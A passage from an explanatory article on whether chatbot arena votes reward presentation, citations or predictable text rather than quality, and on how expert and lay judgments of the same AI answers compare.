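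This result is some evidence against the idea that voters reward bland text, at least if bland means repetitive. But varied vocabulary isn't necessarily a sign of expert quality. It might come from precise technical terms, which experts would probably welcome, or from needless synonyms. The measure also counts repetition within one answer, not how common the words are elsewhere, so it doesn't test for typicality bias, the preference for familiar and predictable text.

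### Small nudges and large moves

Presentation helps little in predicting a single vote. The statistical model with formatting alone classified 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length and language raised this only to 64.2%. But the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 language models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

An effect that is barely visible in one battle can matter this much because a model that formats heavily gains a few points' advantage in nearly every battle. Where many models have similar scores, a few points can move it many places. The changes were even larger on the live compar:IA site, which applies its own version of style control by default. In July 2026, switching the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

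Zilinskas and colleagues do not take this as proof that the adjustment works. Few people who follow AI would expect to find GPT-5.3 in 47th place, but that expectation comes from other rankings and prior beliefs. Some surprising results also remained after the adjustment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper Google model, still ranked above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Do adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks?

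If style control removes a bias and leaves ability, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that have an answer key. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven benchmarks, matching only identical model versions. The main benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

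| Benchmark | Models matched | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
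| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The raw correlation of 0.717 is evidence against the most extreme version of the critics' case, that voters respond only to decoration. Such voters would not produce this ranking unless decoration closely tracked ability. But the models on compar:IA range from small ones that run on a laptop to the strongest commercial ones, and putting those in roughly the right order is easier than ordering the top ten, which are the models buyers and developers look at.

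Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but each drop was small enough to be due to chance. The seven results are also not independent, since they all compare the same two rankings and many of the same models. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which are among the most interesting cases, were left out because the Epoch index had no matching scores for them. When the team compared compar:IA with LMArena's rankings instead, adjusting for formatting slightly raised the correlation all four times, again by amounts that could be due to chance.

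There is no good evidence that style control makes a ranking a better guide to ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Readers can then at least see which models' positions depend heavily on presentation.

### Misleading polish or better answers?

Two explanations fit these results. Voters may be swayed by presentation whatever the content, in which case style control removes a bias. Or models that write better answers may also organise them better, so that style control discounts part of what made the answers good. Both could be true, in unknown proportions.

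Some of the French results lean towards the second explanation. Models that format more have higher ratings before style control (a correlation of 0.60) and after it (0.46), but both figures come from the same votes, so they can't settle the matter. Voters also seem to like formatting more where it is useful. Code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on programming requests but 6% lower odds on writing tasks. Bold text did well when people asked for advice or a summary, but not when they asked for a translation. The researchers sorted prompts into tasks using keyword rules that nobody has validated, so these task differences are suggestive at best.

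In the full model, bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user had sent one message, but only 3.1% when the user had sent several. The figure for vocabulary variety changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%. This could fit the first explanation. Perhaps bold text impresses people at first glance, and they stop noticing it once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up question. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have asked different questions or received different answers. Only about one vote in nine came from a longer conversation. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore present the idea as a hypothesis.

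An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would make a plain and a formatted version of the same answer, with identical wording, and randomly choose which one a voter sees against a rival answer. Any difference in votes would then come from the formatting. The experiment could also test the hypothesis about longer conversations by checking whether formatting matters more after one message than after several. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them.

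Even a clear result would not show whether formatting misleads voters, because headings and bold text can help a reader. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such signals improved learning on average, so people who prefer the formatted version of a correct answer may be right. Researchers would also need a version of the answer with an error in it, to test whether formatting makes voters more likely to choose it over a correct but plain one. Wu and Aji used part of this design in *Style Over Substance*, giving crowd workers and experts machine-written answers with deliberate flaws.

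The vote data also doesn't record what voters know, and no regression can correct for that. On compar:IA's health questions, bold text went with 36% higher odds of winning in a statistical model that included only formatting. People who can't judge medical advice could be relying on its layout, but it could equally be that doctors like bold text too. The compar:IA release also doesn't identify users, so nobody can check whether the same person voted many times.

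### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are a better test of whether voters check what they read, because voters can open the links. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. The section collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks in spring 2025. The team, which included two of the arena's founders, added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS had done.

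Longer answers again did better, with a coefficient of 0.334, or about 40% higher odds of winning. The coefficient fell to 0.156 when users only wanted to look up a fact, so how much voters favor length depends on what they asked for. Answers that cited more sources had 23% higher odds. Answers that linked to programming sites, community blogs and social media did slightly better, while those that linked to Wikipedia did worse. After reading some of the losing answers, the researchers suggested that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for recent events.

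They then took about 800 conversations, had a language model split each answer into separate claims, and compared each claim with the page it cited. The number of citations that supported their claims had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient, 0.27. They found no significant effect for citations that contradicted their claims.

This is the most direct evidence in the vote data for Surge's complaint that voters reward answers for looking competent. It also comes from a team with little reason to embarrass the arena. But Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational. Some of the irrelevant citations pointed to pages on a related subject, and others accompanied claims that differed only subtly from the source. An answer with many citations may also cover more material, which voters could like regardless of the citations.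 An experiment could again help, for instance by swapping good links for irrelevant ones while leaving the text unchanged.

Another part of the study reflects better on voters. The team entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena twice, with and without web search, and removed the inline citations from the search version so that they couldn't influence the vote. Neither version had a significant lead overall in 544 battles, but voters significantly preferred the search version on factual questions. Its answers typically contained more exact figures, dates and names, so voters tended to choose the more specific answer over the more generic one. They may have recognised better information or merely liked the look of precision.

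### Harsher voters, same preferences

Surface features might sway voters less as they get used to chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published in November 2026, offers some evidence on how voters change, although its votes date from May 2023 to August 2024. It uses 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, so any change in the verdicts on a given pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the site.

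Voters became much harder to please. For the same pair of models, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, since it was nearly as large after the researchers controlled for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty. A change in who voted can't fully explain it either, because the same voters became harsher over time. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote than earlier newcomers had been.

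A typical model from August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet across all battles, voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). The researchers attribute this to rising standards, since people judge a chatbot against the others they have used.

When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the higher-rated model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. This consistency makes arena rankings, which rest on these choices, more trustworthy in one respect. But the rejection rate rose for nearly every unchanged model, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have concluded that these models were getting worse. The researchers could remove most of this drift from one model's results by subtracting the drift in battles between other unchanged models.

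The stable choices give no sign that voters learned from experience to discount polish. If they had, models that relied on polish should have won less often against plainer rivals, although gains and losses in different pairs could have cancelled out. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* likewise found that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time in a later set of votes, from April to July 2025.

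Voters with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than less experienced voters in the same month. This doesn't mean their votes were better informed, because they may have read the answers more closely or read them just as quickly but expected more. The data also doesn't include voters' professions. It identifies people only by a code derived from their network address, which researchers can use to count how often someone has voted but not to check whether they have relevant expertise.

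## Do people prefer familiar, predictable text?

None of the features in those regressions measures how ordinary an answer is. An answer can be original or clichéd whether it is long, cheerful and full of bold headings or just two plain lines. The most literal criticism of arenas is that people have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer an answer because it is typical.

Psychology gives some reason to expect that people prefer familiar, predictable text. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that these tendencies affect the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. The researchers think this helps explain why a chatbot so often tells the same joke when asked for one about coffee.

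### Estimating the bias

To measure how typical a text is, Zhang and colleagues used base models. A base model has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, but its developer has not yet trained it to act as an assistant. It assigns a probability to every word of an answer, given the prompt and the words before it, so a text made of stock phrases gets a higher probability than an odd one. Their model of a rater's reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

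$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the base model assigns to the answer, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out in a comparison. The weight $\alpha$ is the typicality bias. If it is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

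Estimating $\alpha$ requires comparing answers of equal quality. The team used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness score. Within these pairs, the difference in average log-probability per token predicted which answer got the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07.

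An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had 42 to 47% higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness score. That would raise its chance of winning an even match from 50% to about 59%, equivalent to a lead of 61 to 67 Arena points. LMSYS found a smaller effect for length, 43 points, but the two figures come from different people judging different answers.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at four other preference datasets, where they could not match answers for correctness. They counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one under each of five base models. The results ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the preferred answers may have been both better and more predictable. One of the datasets also contains judgements by GPT-4 instead of people. The effect was smallest, at 51.6% to 56.4%,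 in a set of summaries that people had compared.

### Predictable or just clear?

Two answers with the same correctness score can still differ in clarity, completeness and how well they fit the request. If clearer answers are also more predictable, $\alpha$ includes some of the credit that raters gave for clarity. The regression also has no term for length, so $\alpha$ could include some of the effect of length if the longer answers tended to be more predictable per token.

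Predictability is hard to separate from quality. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tried to produce pairs of short stories, both by the same language model, that were equally good but differed in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, did make them less predictable, but it also damaged some of the stories. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries.

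The two researchers then rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Eight pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers had chosen four of them for their unusually wide gaps in predictability. A rater who preferred the predictable story in these pairs might just have been avoiding nonsense, and some of HelpSteer's raters may have done the same.

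### How a small bias could produce one joke

Even a modest bias could have large effects once developers train on it. In a common form of preference training, the model learns to produce answers with high rewards but pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. With $\beta$ for the strength of that penalty, the best possible result of the training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

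Among equally good answers, the quality term is the same and cancels out. The trained model therefore uses the base model's probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$ and rescaled to add up to 100%. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Suppose a base model knows four equally good jokes about coffee. With $\alpha$ at 0.57, a penalty of 0.57 gives $\gamma = 2$, and a weaker penalty of 0.1 gives $\gamma = 6.7$:

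| Joke | Base model | Trained, $\gamma = 2$ | Trained, $\gamma = 6.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 0.8% |
| D | 10% | 3% | under 0.01% |

In the last column, a model that could tell four good jokes almost always tells the first. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. Collecting more ratings would not prevent it, because a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reproduce their bias.

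Better jokes can still overcome the bias. For the model in the last column to tell joke D as often as joke A, raters who ignored typicality would have to prefer D about 72% of the time. Without the bias, 53% would be enough. So an unusual answer has to be clearly better for the model to give it as often as a typical one, which would put expert answers at a real disadvantage when they are only subtly better.

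However, these figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the equation measures typicality by the log-probability of the whole answer, while the 0.57 estimate uses the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the effective weight on a whole answer is $\alpha$ divided by its length. For jokes of 20 tokens each and a penalty of 0.1, $\gamma$ would then be about 1.3 instead of 6.7, and joke A would rise from 40% to only 44%. The theory explains how a taste for typical text would reduce variety, but we can't determine the size of that reduction from the measured bias.

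### What else makes chatbots repeat themselves

The loss of variety is easy to see in characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 language models write stories in four languages. When the models received no special instructions about names, two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. Names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring.

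Raters' taste is only one possible cause of repetitive writing. Developers usually train a base model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) before they train it on preferences. Repetitive examples can teach a model to repeat itself even if no rater likes the repetition. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe a study that traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

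Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training then reduced it. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small open models through training and found that almost all the change came during fine-tuning, before preference training. In the Zephyr family, an outside model's average surprise per token was 24.9% lower for stories written after fine-tuning than for the base model's stories, and 24.0% lower after preference training. The OLMo-2 family showed a smaller drop with the same timing.

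These studies measure different things, since each story can be predictable without the stories being alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data. Preference training probably contributes to the sameness of chatbots, but this is not good evidence of what raters like.

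### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers are. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then used these lists to score the similarity between answers, with 1 for the same meaning. In 79% of cases, answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

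Jiang and colleagues compared their results only with answers to unrelated requests, which have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher than that. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested.

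Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity. About 90% of the models' answers about time in the original study used that metaphor, but without human answers for comparison, nobody could tell whether the models were less imaginative than people.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with answers that volunteers had written to 390 prompts in 13 languages. Two people's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers by two different models and 0.857 for two answers by the same model. Different models' answers were more similar than different people's in every language except Basque. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters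 and found that the same model's answers were still more similar than different people's, but they did not repeat this check for different models.

Models do seem to write more alike than people do. This limits what we can learn about taste from arena votes, because voters can choose only between the two answers they see. If both answers compare time to a river, the vote can't show whether the voter would have preferred something fresher.

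### Where people disagree

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each item, far more than the usual handful. The raters scored 750 answers to 50 open-ended requests and compared 500 pairs. They often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs they were almost evenly divided.

The team then compared the average human scores with those of six reward models and four model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. They also tested 56 language models' likelihood scores, which measure how typical an answer is. All three kinds of score followed human ratings less closely when people disagreed or when answers were similar in quality.

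Some of this drop is unavoidable. Any imperfect score will correlate less well with human ratings among answers that people rate almost the same, because there is less difference to detect. But the drop still matters in practice. If people like two answers equally on average and a reward model scores one higher, training will push the chatbot towards that one. The chatbot then loses variety even though the raters had no shared preference for the answer it kept.

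Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training also makes model judges prefer predictable writing. They had the two families write stories, then showed each version of each model 200 pairs of stories by the other family. When they asked which story in a pair was better, no trained version's estimated preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. The study used only ten story prompts, so its margin of error allows for an increase of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

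This result concerns changes during training, and a base model can already slightly prefer predictable text. These were also small general-purpose models, and a reward model trained directly on human choices could pick up more of the raters' bias. Still, the result counts against assuming that every stage of preference training strengthens a preference for typical text. Other preferences changed more. The trained judges favoured longer stories more strongly when choosing which was more creative, and one of them picked a scrambled version over the intact story 87% of the time.

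### Do arena voters share the bias?

The HelpSteer result is reasonable evidence that paid raters favour predictable text, though it may partly reflect a liking for clear text. There is no comparable evidence for arena voters, because none of these studies measured how typical the answers in arena battles were. Unlike paid raters, arena voters judge answers to their own questions, without a rating guide, and many of them have used chatbots a lot. They might favour whatever reads easily, or they might tire of clichés sooner than paid raters do. The compar:IA votes for varied vocabulary don't settle the question, because clichéd text can also have a varied vocabulary.

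Even if arena voters share typicality bias, it affects the ranking only to the extent that some models write more predictably than others. If the bias is as strong as in HelpSteer, a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation more predictable than a rival's would gain more than 60 points, but with a tenth of that difference it would gain about 6. The similarity between models suggests that their differences in predictability may be small. In that case, the bias would hardly change their order on the leaderboard and would do most of its harm through training, by making all the models more alike.

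Researchers could test this on existing public votes. They would have a base model score how predictable both answers in each battle are, then add the difference to the style-control regression, alongside length and formatting. A positive coefficient would show that predictable answers win more often, but not that voters were choosing worse answers. For a routine medical question, the most predictable answer may be the standard advice that any doctor would give. Experts would have to judge the same answers to determine whether the crowd's favourites are worse.

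## Experts and lay people judging the same answers

Several teams have compared how experts and lay people judge the same texts. Some had experts re-judge votes from an arena, and others ran experiments with both groups. Many report how often the groups agreed, and that figure is easy to misread.

### How to read an agreement rate

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early comparison of human and AI judges, defines agreement as the probability that two judges, one picked at random from each group, give the same verdict on a random question. Two people who vote by tossing a coin will agree 50% of the time.

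Chance agreement is higher when one model usually wins. If two judges each choose the stronger model in 80% of battles, they will agree in 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if their choices in individual battles are unrelated. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

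Lay people can't realistically be expected to agree with experts more often than experts agree with each other. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured expert agreement in *SciArena*, using a site where researchers compare AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. A second expert from a closely related field agreed with the first on 82% of 400 pairs of answers. When experts judged the same pair again at least two weeks later, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time.

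Other people are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants who repeated a comparison favoured the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" (73.9%) than "slightly better" (58.6%).

Suppose one answer is always better and experts pick it 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, two experts will agree 82% of the time, as they did on SciArena. A crowd voter who picks the better answer 75% of the time will agree with an expert 70% of the time.

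How ties are counted can change the figure even more. In Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, experts compared long research reports by AI systems. They agreed with each other 55.0% of the time if a tie from one expert and a winner from the other counted as disagreement, but 82.9% under a more lenient count. The team describes the lenient count as giving half credit, but half credit could raise the rate to 77.5% at most, so the actual rule must have been more generous.

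### Arena votes, judged again

In the original Chatbot Arena paper, Chiang and colleagues compared crowd votes with expert judgments on 160 random battles in which GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, faced Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who didn't know which model had written which answer and checked facts with a search engine. They spent three to five minutes on each battle. The study therefore compares ordinary voters with careful, well-educated ones, not with specialists in the subject of each prompt.

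The last column below is an estimate of chance agreement, calculated from how often each judge chose GPT-4 Turbo.

| Opponent | Judges compared | Actual agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
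| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded from the agreement rates that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed most of the gap between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They thought the experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts had no right answer.

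The result looks weaker when compared with chance. In the battles against Llama, the crowd agreed with the experts about as often as expected from the win rates alone. But in the battles against GPT-3.5, the crowd did better, and agreed with the second expert more often than the first expert did. These estimates of chance agreement assume that ties were rare. If the published rates treat a tie as a separate verdict, chance agreement would be lower and the crowd would look better.

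The crowd and the experts agreed on which model was best. GPT-4 Turbo won 81.2% of its battles against Llama according to the crowd, a lead of 254 Arena points, and 86.9% and 89.4% according to the experts, leads of 329 and 370 points. Random mistakes shrink a lead in this way without reversing it. But these models were far apart, so the comparison can't show how well the crowd ranks models that are nearly equal.

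Miroyan and colleagues later had three experts re-judge 100 of the web-search votes in Search Arena to check whether people were voting at random. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, with a margin of error of at least nine points either way because the sample was so small. This makes random voting unlikely, but many of the votes could still be mistaken.

The votes on SciArena suggest that expertise changes what people reward. Its first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers. Zhao and colleagues estimated how features of an answer went with their votes, using the same kind of regression as the Search Arena team:

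| Feature of the answer | Search Arena's crowd | SciArena's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 |

Researchers penalised bad citations, whereas the crowd had rewarded them. (SciArena's last figure also covers citations that contradict the claim.) Expertise may not be the only cause of this difference, because SciArena also removes formatting from the answers, its questions are about research, and its first voters had an hour of training. Still, the result is good evidence that people who know a literature look at what a citation supports, and it fits the critics' account of the crowd better than the agreement rates do.

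SciArena also accepts votes from the wider research community. Three of the study's authors reviewed 150 of these votes but couldn't assess 17 because they didn't know the subject. Of the other 133, they called 73.7% clearly reasonable, 17.3% debatable and 9.0% wrong. The reviewers were assessing their own platform, and asking whether a vote is reasonable is an easier test than judging the answers afresh.

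### Surge's 500 votes

Surge AI reports a far worse result for LMArena. It disagreed with 52% of 500 votes and calls those votes "wrong" in a heading of its essay.

If every vote had picked one of two answers, the crowd would have agreed with Surge 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss. That is hard to reconcile with the 68 to 83% in the other checks. The essay doesn't explain how Surge chose the votes, who judged them, how many people judged each one or whether they already knew the result. It also doesn't explain how Surge counted ties or how often its judges agreed with each other. Under a strict count of ties, the experts who compared research reports disagreed with each other 45% of the time, so a 52% rate of disagreement with the crowd could be only slightly higher than normal.

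The essay's two examples are more persuasive. In one, a user asked about *The Wizard of Oz*, and the winning answer placed a line of Dorothy's at her first sight of the Emerald City. The losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer described a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so a baker who believed the answer could have almost twice as much batter as the pan holds.

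These are plain errors, and voters rewarded them. But Surge picked the examples, and two cases can't show how common such votes are. Surge also sells paid annotation, the alternative to free votes. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images, recruited expert annotators through Surge and offered them $250 an hour. Until someone can repeat the analysis, the 52% figure deserves little weight.

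### Fiction for two audiences

The clearest disagreement between experts and lay readers comes from fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated and a description of the new passage's content.

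The 28 writers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. The team also recruited 516 general readers online, all with college degrees, to make the same blind comparisons. Together, the two groups made 10,920 judgments of writing quality and of resemblance to the original author.

On quality, the odds ratio for AI writing was 0.13 among the trained readers and 1.82 among the general readers. A ratio below 1 means that readers preferred the human passages. These ratios look more extreme than the choices behind them, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With $p$ for the share of choices that went to the AI,

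$$\text{odds ratio} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57%. Human writing therefore led by 177 Arena points among trained readers and trailed by 52 among general readers. If both groups voted in one arena, human writing would win only if trained readers cast more than about 24% of the votes.

Trained readers also agreed with each other much more than general readers did. Their kappa for quality was 0.41, which corresponds to making the same choice in about 77% of cases. General readers had a kappa of 0.08 and made the same choice in about 55% of cases. As a group, general readers leaned towards AI fiction, but any two of them agreed little more often than chance, so it would be misleading to say that general readers like it. A blind quiz in The New York Times, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, found a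 similarly slight lean, with 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferring the AI passages.

The low agreement could reflect varied tastes or less careful reading. Trained readers earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the groups differed in pay as well as training. The trained readers were also judging work by people from programmes like their own, and might have favoured a style those programmes teach.

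### What fine-tuning changed

The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one version per author. This changed the trained readers' verdict:

| AI writing | Readers | Odds ratio for quality | Share of choices for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Trained | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted | General | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 5.42 | 70% |

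Both groups now preferred the AI's writing to that of trained human writers. Trained readers also judged it closer to the original author's style 74% of the time, and general readers 80% of the time. Training the model and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, describe what appears to be the same experiment with 131 lay judges, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. They counted the majority verdict on each pair, from three experts or five lay judges. When the AI was only prompted, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs and lay judges in 44.0%. This gap of 38.7 percentage points fell to 6.7 after fine-tuning, too small to distinguish from zero with 90 pairs. The larger set of individual judgments still shows a gap of about 12 points after fine-tuning.

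The size of the gap between trained and general readers depends on the writing. The more confidently a software detector identified a passage as AI-written, the less likely trained readers were to choose it, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. When fine-tuned models wrote the passages, the detector missed 97% of them, and clichés no longer explained a significant part of the trained readers' choices. General readers had not marked down recognisably AI-written text even before fine-tuning.

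This is the closest these studies come to supporting the claim that lay people tolerate typical text and experts don't. The judges' written reasons also fit that claim. Lay judges often praised passages that "flowed well" or were easy to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' motives and particular images. But some experts worried about their own choices when they learned which passages were AI-written, and one suspected that she had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

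The experiment compares AI writing with human writing, whereas an arena compares AI models with each other. As with typicality bias, voters' taste for or against clichés affects an arena's ranking only if some models use more of them than others. The result therefore matters most for a model that writes unusually well. Judging by the prompted passages, some crowd voters might not reward such a model for avoiding habits they don't notice or mind.

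### Dismissive or kind?

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts and a varying number of lay crowd workers rate replies to someone in distress. The replies came from 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Both groups answered the same questions, such as how far the reply dismissed the person's emotions.

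The experts agreed with each other fairly well, with a median kappa of 0.58 across 21 questions. They agreed less with crowd workers, with a median kappa of 0.33. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

Experts and crowd workers differed most on conversations that the experts found dismissive. In 48% of these, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One reply began by saying that everyone wishes things were different. Experts found it dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something that happens to everybody. Only one of four crowd workers agreed. The other three said it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding.

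Averaging several crowd ratings did not bring them up to the experts' level of agreement, and neither did the hour of training given to crowd workers for one set of conversations. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay people may give a reply credit for good intentions, while experts judge the words against a theory of good support.

But when the people who had asked for support rated the replies, the crowd came closer to their ratings than the experts did. On six of nine questions with such ratings, the median kappa was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. These questions ask whether a reply would make someone feel understood, accepted or cared for, which the person who received it can normally judge best. The researchers warn that both groups may have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating the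 experts' ratings as the correct ones, because an expert may be right that a reply breaks the rules of good listening but still misjudge how it made someone feel.

### When experts disagree

Defenders of arenas can point out that experts often disagree too. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal asked four computer science undergraduates to rate answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students rated five qualities, including reasoning and writing style. They had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but their agreement, measured by kappa, never exceeded 0.27 and was sometimes below zero. They were not experts in education, but the result shows that care alone does little to produce agreement when a question has many good answers.

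Specialists also disagree with each other. For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer science researchers compare AI-written research proposals in fields they said they knew. Two researchers gave the same verdict on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, though they could also choose a tie or reject both proposals. Yet the ranking of AI systems hardly changed when the team repeatedly left out half of the judges. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full ranking.

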